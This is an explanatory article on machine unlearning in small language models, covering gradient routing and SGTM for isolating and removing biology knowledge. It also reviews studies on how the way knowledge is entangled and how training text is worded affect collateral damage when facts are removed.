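| A random 10% of other articles | The program switches off the reserved part | The rest only |
| The remaining 90% | Ordinary training | All |

The second row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the engineer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

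The earlier version of gradient routing masked the gradients of activations instead of weights. The error signal passes back through the activations to reach earlier layers, so this masking disturbed the training of other weights. It also let the unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved part.

Labels are never perfect, since an article about medicine may contain a lot of biology. To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving some weights for Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7 per cent of that unlabelled text. It seems that once the reserved weights had begun to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed them too. Less Spanish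 leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

The researchers trained models on Wikipedia to compare SGTM with leaving articles out of the training data. A weak filter omitted the biology articles, and a strict one also omitted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model.

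They also trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did. This took 50 steps after unlearning with RMU, 325 with the weak filter, and 350 with either the strict filter or SGTM. This comparison is close to a fair relearning test, because the filtered models had never seen the labelled articles. The SGTM model was somewhat worse at general text, which might have slowed its relearning. When the researchers allowed for this, its later relearning matched that of the weakly filtered model. SGTM therefore seems to have removed about as much as leaving out the biology articles would have.

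These models are very small, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions. The researchers also expect that someone could still supply the missing biology in a prompt.

### Six models with graded separation

SGTM stores biology knowledge in known weights and separates it from other knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used SGTM only for the separation. They left the reserved weights in place and applied standard unlearning methods that used no information about how the models had been trained.

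The researchers trained six models of the same design and size as the Wikipedia model, on the same kind of data. One had ordinary training throughout. The others switched to SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the steps. To measure separation, they averaged the final-layer activations for each sample of text and compared the results for biology with those for other subjects. On three measures, separation increased with the share of SGTM training. It rose most between 40 and 60 per cent, so the models are closer to two groups than to an even spread.

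The researchers then made each model unlearn biology in three ways: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent puts extra weight on the words that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The researchers compared the damage once the error on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning a correct next token typically got about a third less probability than before.

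The table shows how much more damage the ordinary model suffered than the most separated ones:

| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as much, within the margin of error | Slightly more, within the margin of error |
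| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence, so a factor of four is a small difference in absolute terms. One RMU result also does not fit the trend, since the model with 20 per cent SGTM did about as well as the most separated models.

Medicine, chemistry and earth science were a harder test because they are close to biology and none of the methods trained on them, so nothing protected them during unlearning. The researchers suspect that RMU's effects on these subjects were too small to rank the models.

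This design rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method as explanations. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more about the models than their entanglement. SGTM also gathers biology into a few heads and units, so location is an obvious alternative explanation. An unlearning method that isn't given their location might still change these heads and units most, because they have the most influence on biology text. There was also only one model for each amount of SGTM.

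Even so, this is better evidence that overlap causes collateral damage than earlier studies provided, because they kept the model fixed and varied the data or the method. It doesn't show whether the more separated models lost their knowledge of biology or only suppressed it, because the researchers measured forgetting by the models' predictions and did not try to restore it.

### How the training text affects later removal

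How a model learns a fact can affect how easily the fact can be removed, even when no weights are reserved for it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught language models facts about invented people, such as who their fathers were, and tried to remove some of the facts by gradient ascent or by subtracting weight changes. Removal worked better when the models had learned each fact in several wordings rather than only one.

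This is surprising, because the models trained on several wordings had learned the facts better. Before unlearning, one of them gave the right answer an average probability of 0.68 in a new wording, compared with 0.47 for a model trained on a single wording. Perhaps varied wordings lead a model to store a fact apart from any particular sentence, but this result alone can't establish that.

When the models had learned the same facts from short biographies, removing one fact while keeping the others from the same biography was much harder. Removal worked better when the request covered whole biographies. Most real text mixes facts this way, and a person who wants their address removed may be happy for their published work to stay.

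Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts are harder to remove. They mapped which characters appear together in the Harry Potter books and which US senators appear together in Wikipedia articles. They then gave each question a score, which was higher if it contained more names or if those names were closer to prominent figures on the map.

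Before unlearning, four models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Unlearning by training the models to give generic continuations weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other answers reversed it, to between −0.14 and −0.25. The researchers suggest that well-connected facts share more weights with the rest of the forget set, so gradient ascent damages them repeatedly.

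They also rewrote low-scoring questions to mention more names. This raised accuracy from 11 to 69 per cent in models treated with the first method, but lowered it from 13 to 4 per cent in models treated with gradient ascent. They take this as proof of cause and effect, but the score describes a question's wording, not how the model stores the answer, and extra names can serve as cues. Another of their results is evidence against this interpretation. Questions with an appeal to authority had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent the models answered them correctly more often than the plain versions in all eight comparisons.

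These connections are mostly among facts that are all meant to be removed. Collateral damage depends on overlap with knowledge that should be kept, which can be hard to foresee. Li, Zhu and colleagues report in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) that removing one entity can damage a model's knowledge of others with overlapping representations, even if their meanings have no obvious connection.

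### What does keeping knowledge apart cost?

The sharing that causes interference also lets a network generalise, and SGTM makes it largely one-way. When the model trains on labelled biology articles, it can use everything it has already learned, but only the weights in the reserved part are updated.

Shilov and colleagues estimate that this slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 per cent. After they removed biology, the model was also worse than an ordinary one at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and earth science. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a model that has never read about biology should know less medicine. The weakly filtered model lost some too, but the SGTM model lost more, either because of the separation itself or because it had also lost the biology that the filter missed. It still did better on these subjects than the strictly filtered model, which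 had read nothing about them.

Wybitul and colleagues measured damage relative to each model's own performance before the removal. The fourfold improvement in the six-model experiment therefore doesn't account for any learning the separation may have prevented.

A model with weights reserved for biology is closer to the separate modules that Hinton and colleagues expected in the brain than to the distributed kind of store that makes selective removal puzzling. Removing biology from it doesn't show that anyone could remove biology from a network that had mixed it with everything else. Engineers also have to choose the category before training starts and label enough examples of it, so no part of the model will be reserved for someone who asks a company to remove their details a year later.

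But the separation is only partial, since nine tenths of the other articles could also change the biology weights. The six models differ in how much they share, and the unlearning methods mostly did less damage in models that shared less. The damage from removal therefore depends partly on how training arranged the knowledge, not only on the fact that many items share a network.

Knowledge is still distributed within the reserved part, which uses the same 1,024 MLP units and 16 attention heads for frogs, ferns and bacteria. Setting them all to zero removes most of the model's knowledge of biology, but an engineer who wants to remove only the knowledge of frogs still has to find a change that leaves the knowledge of ferns intact.
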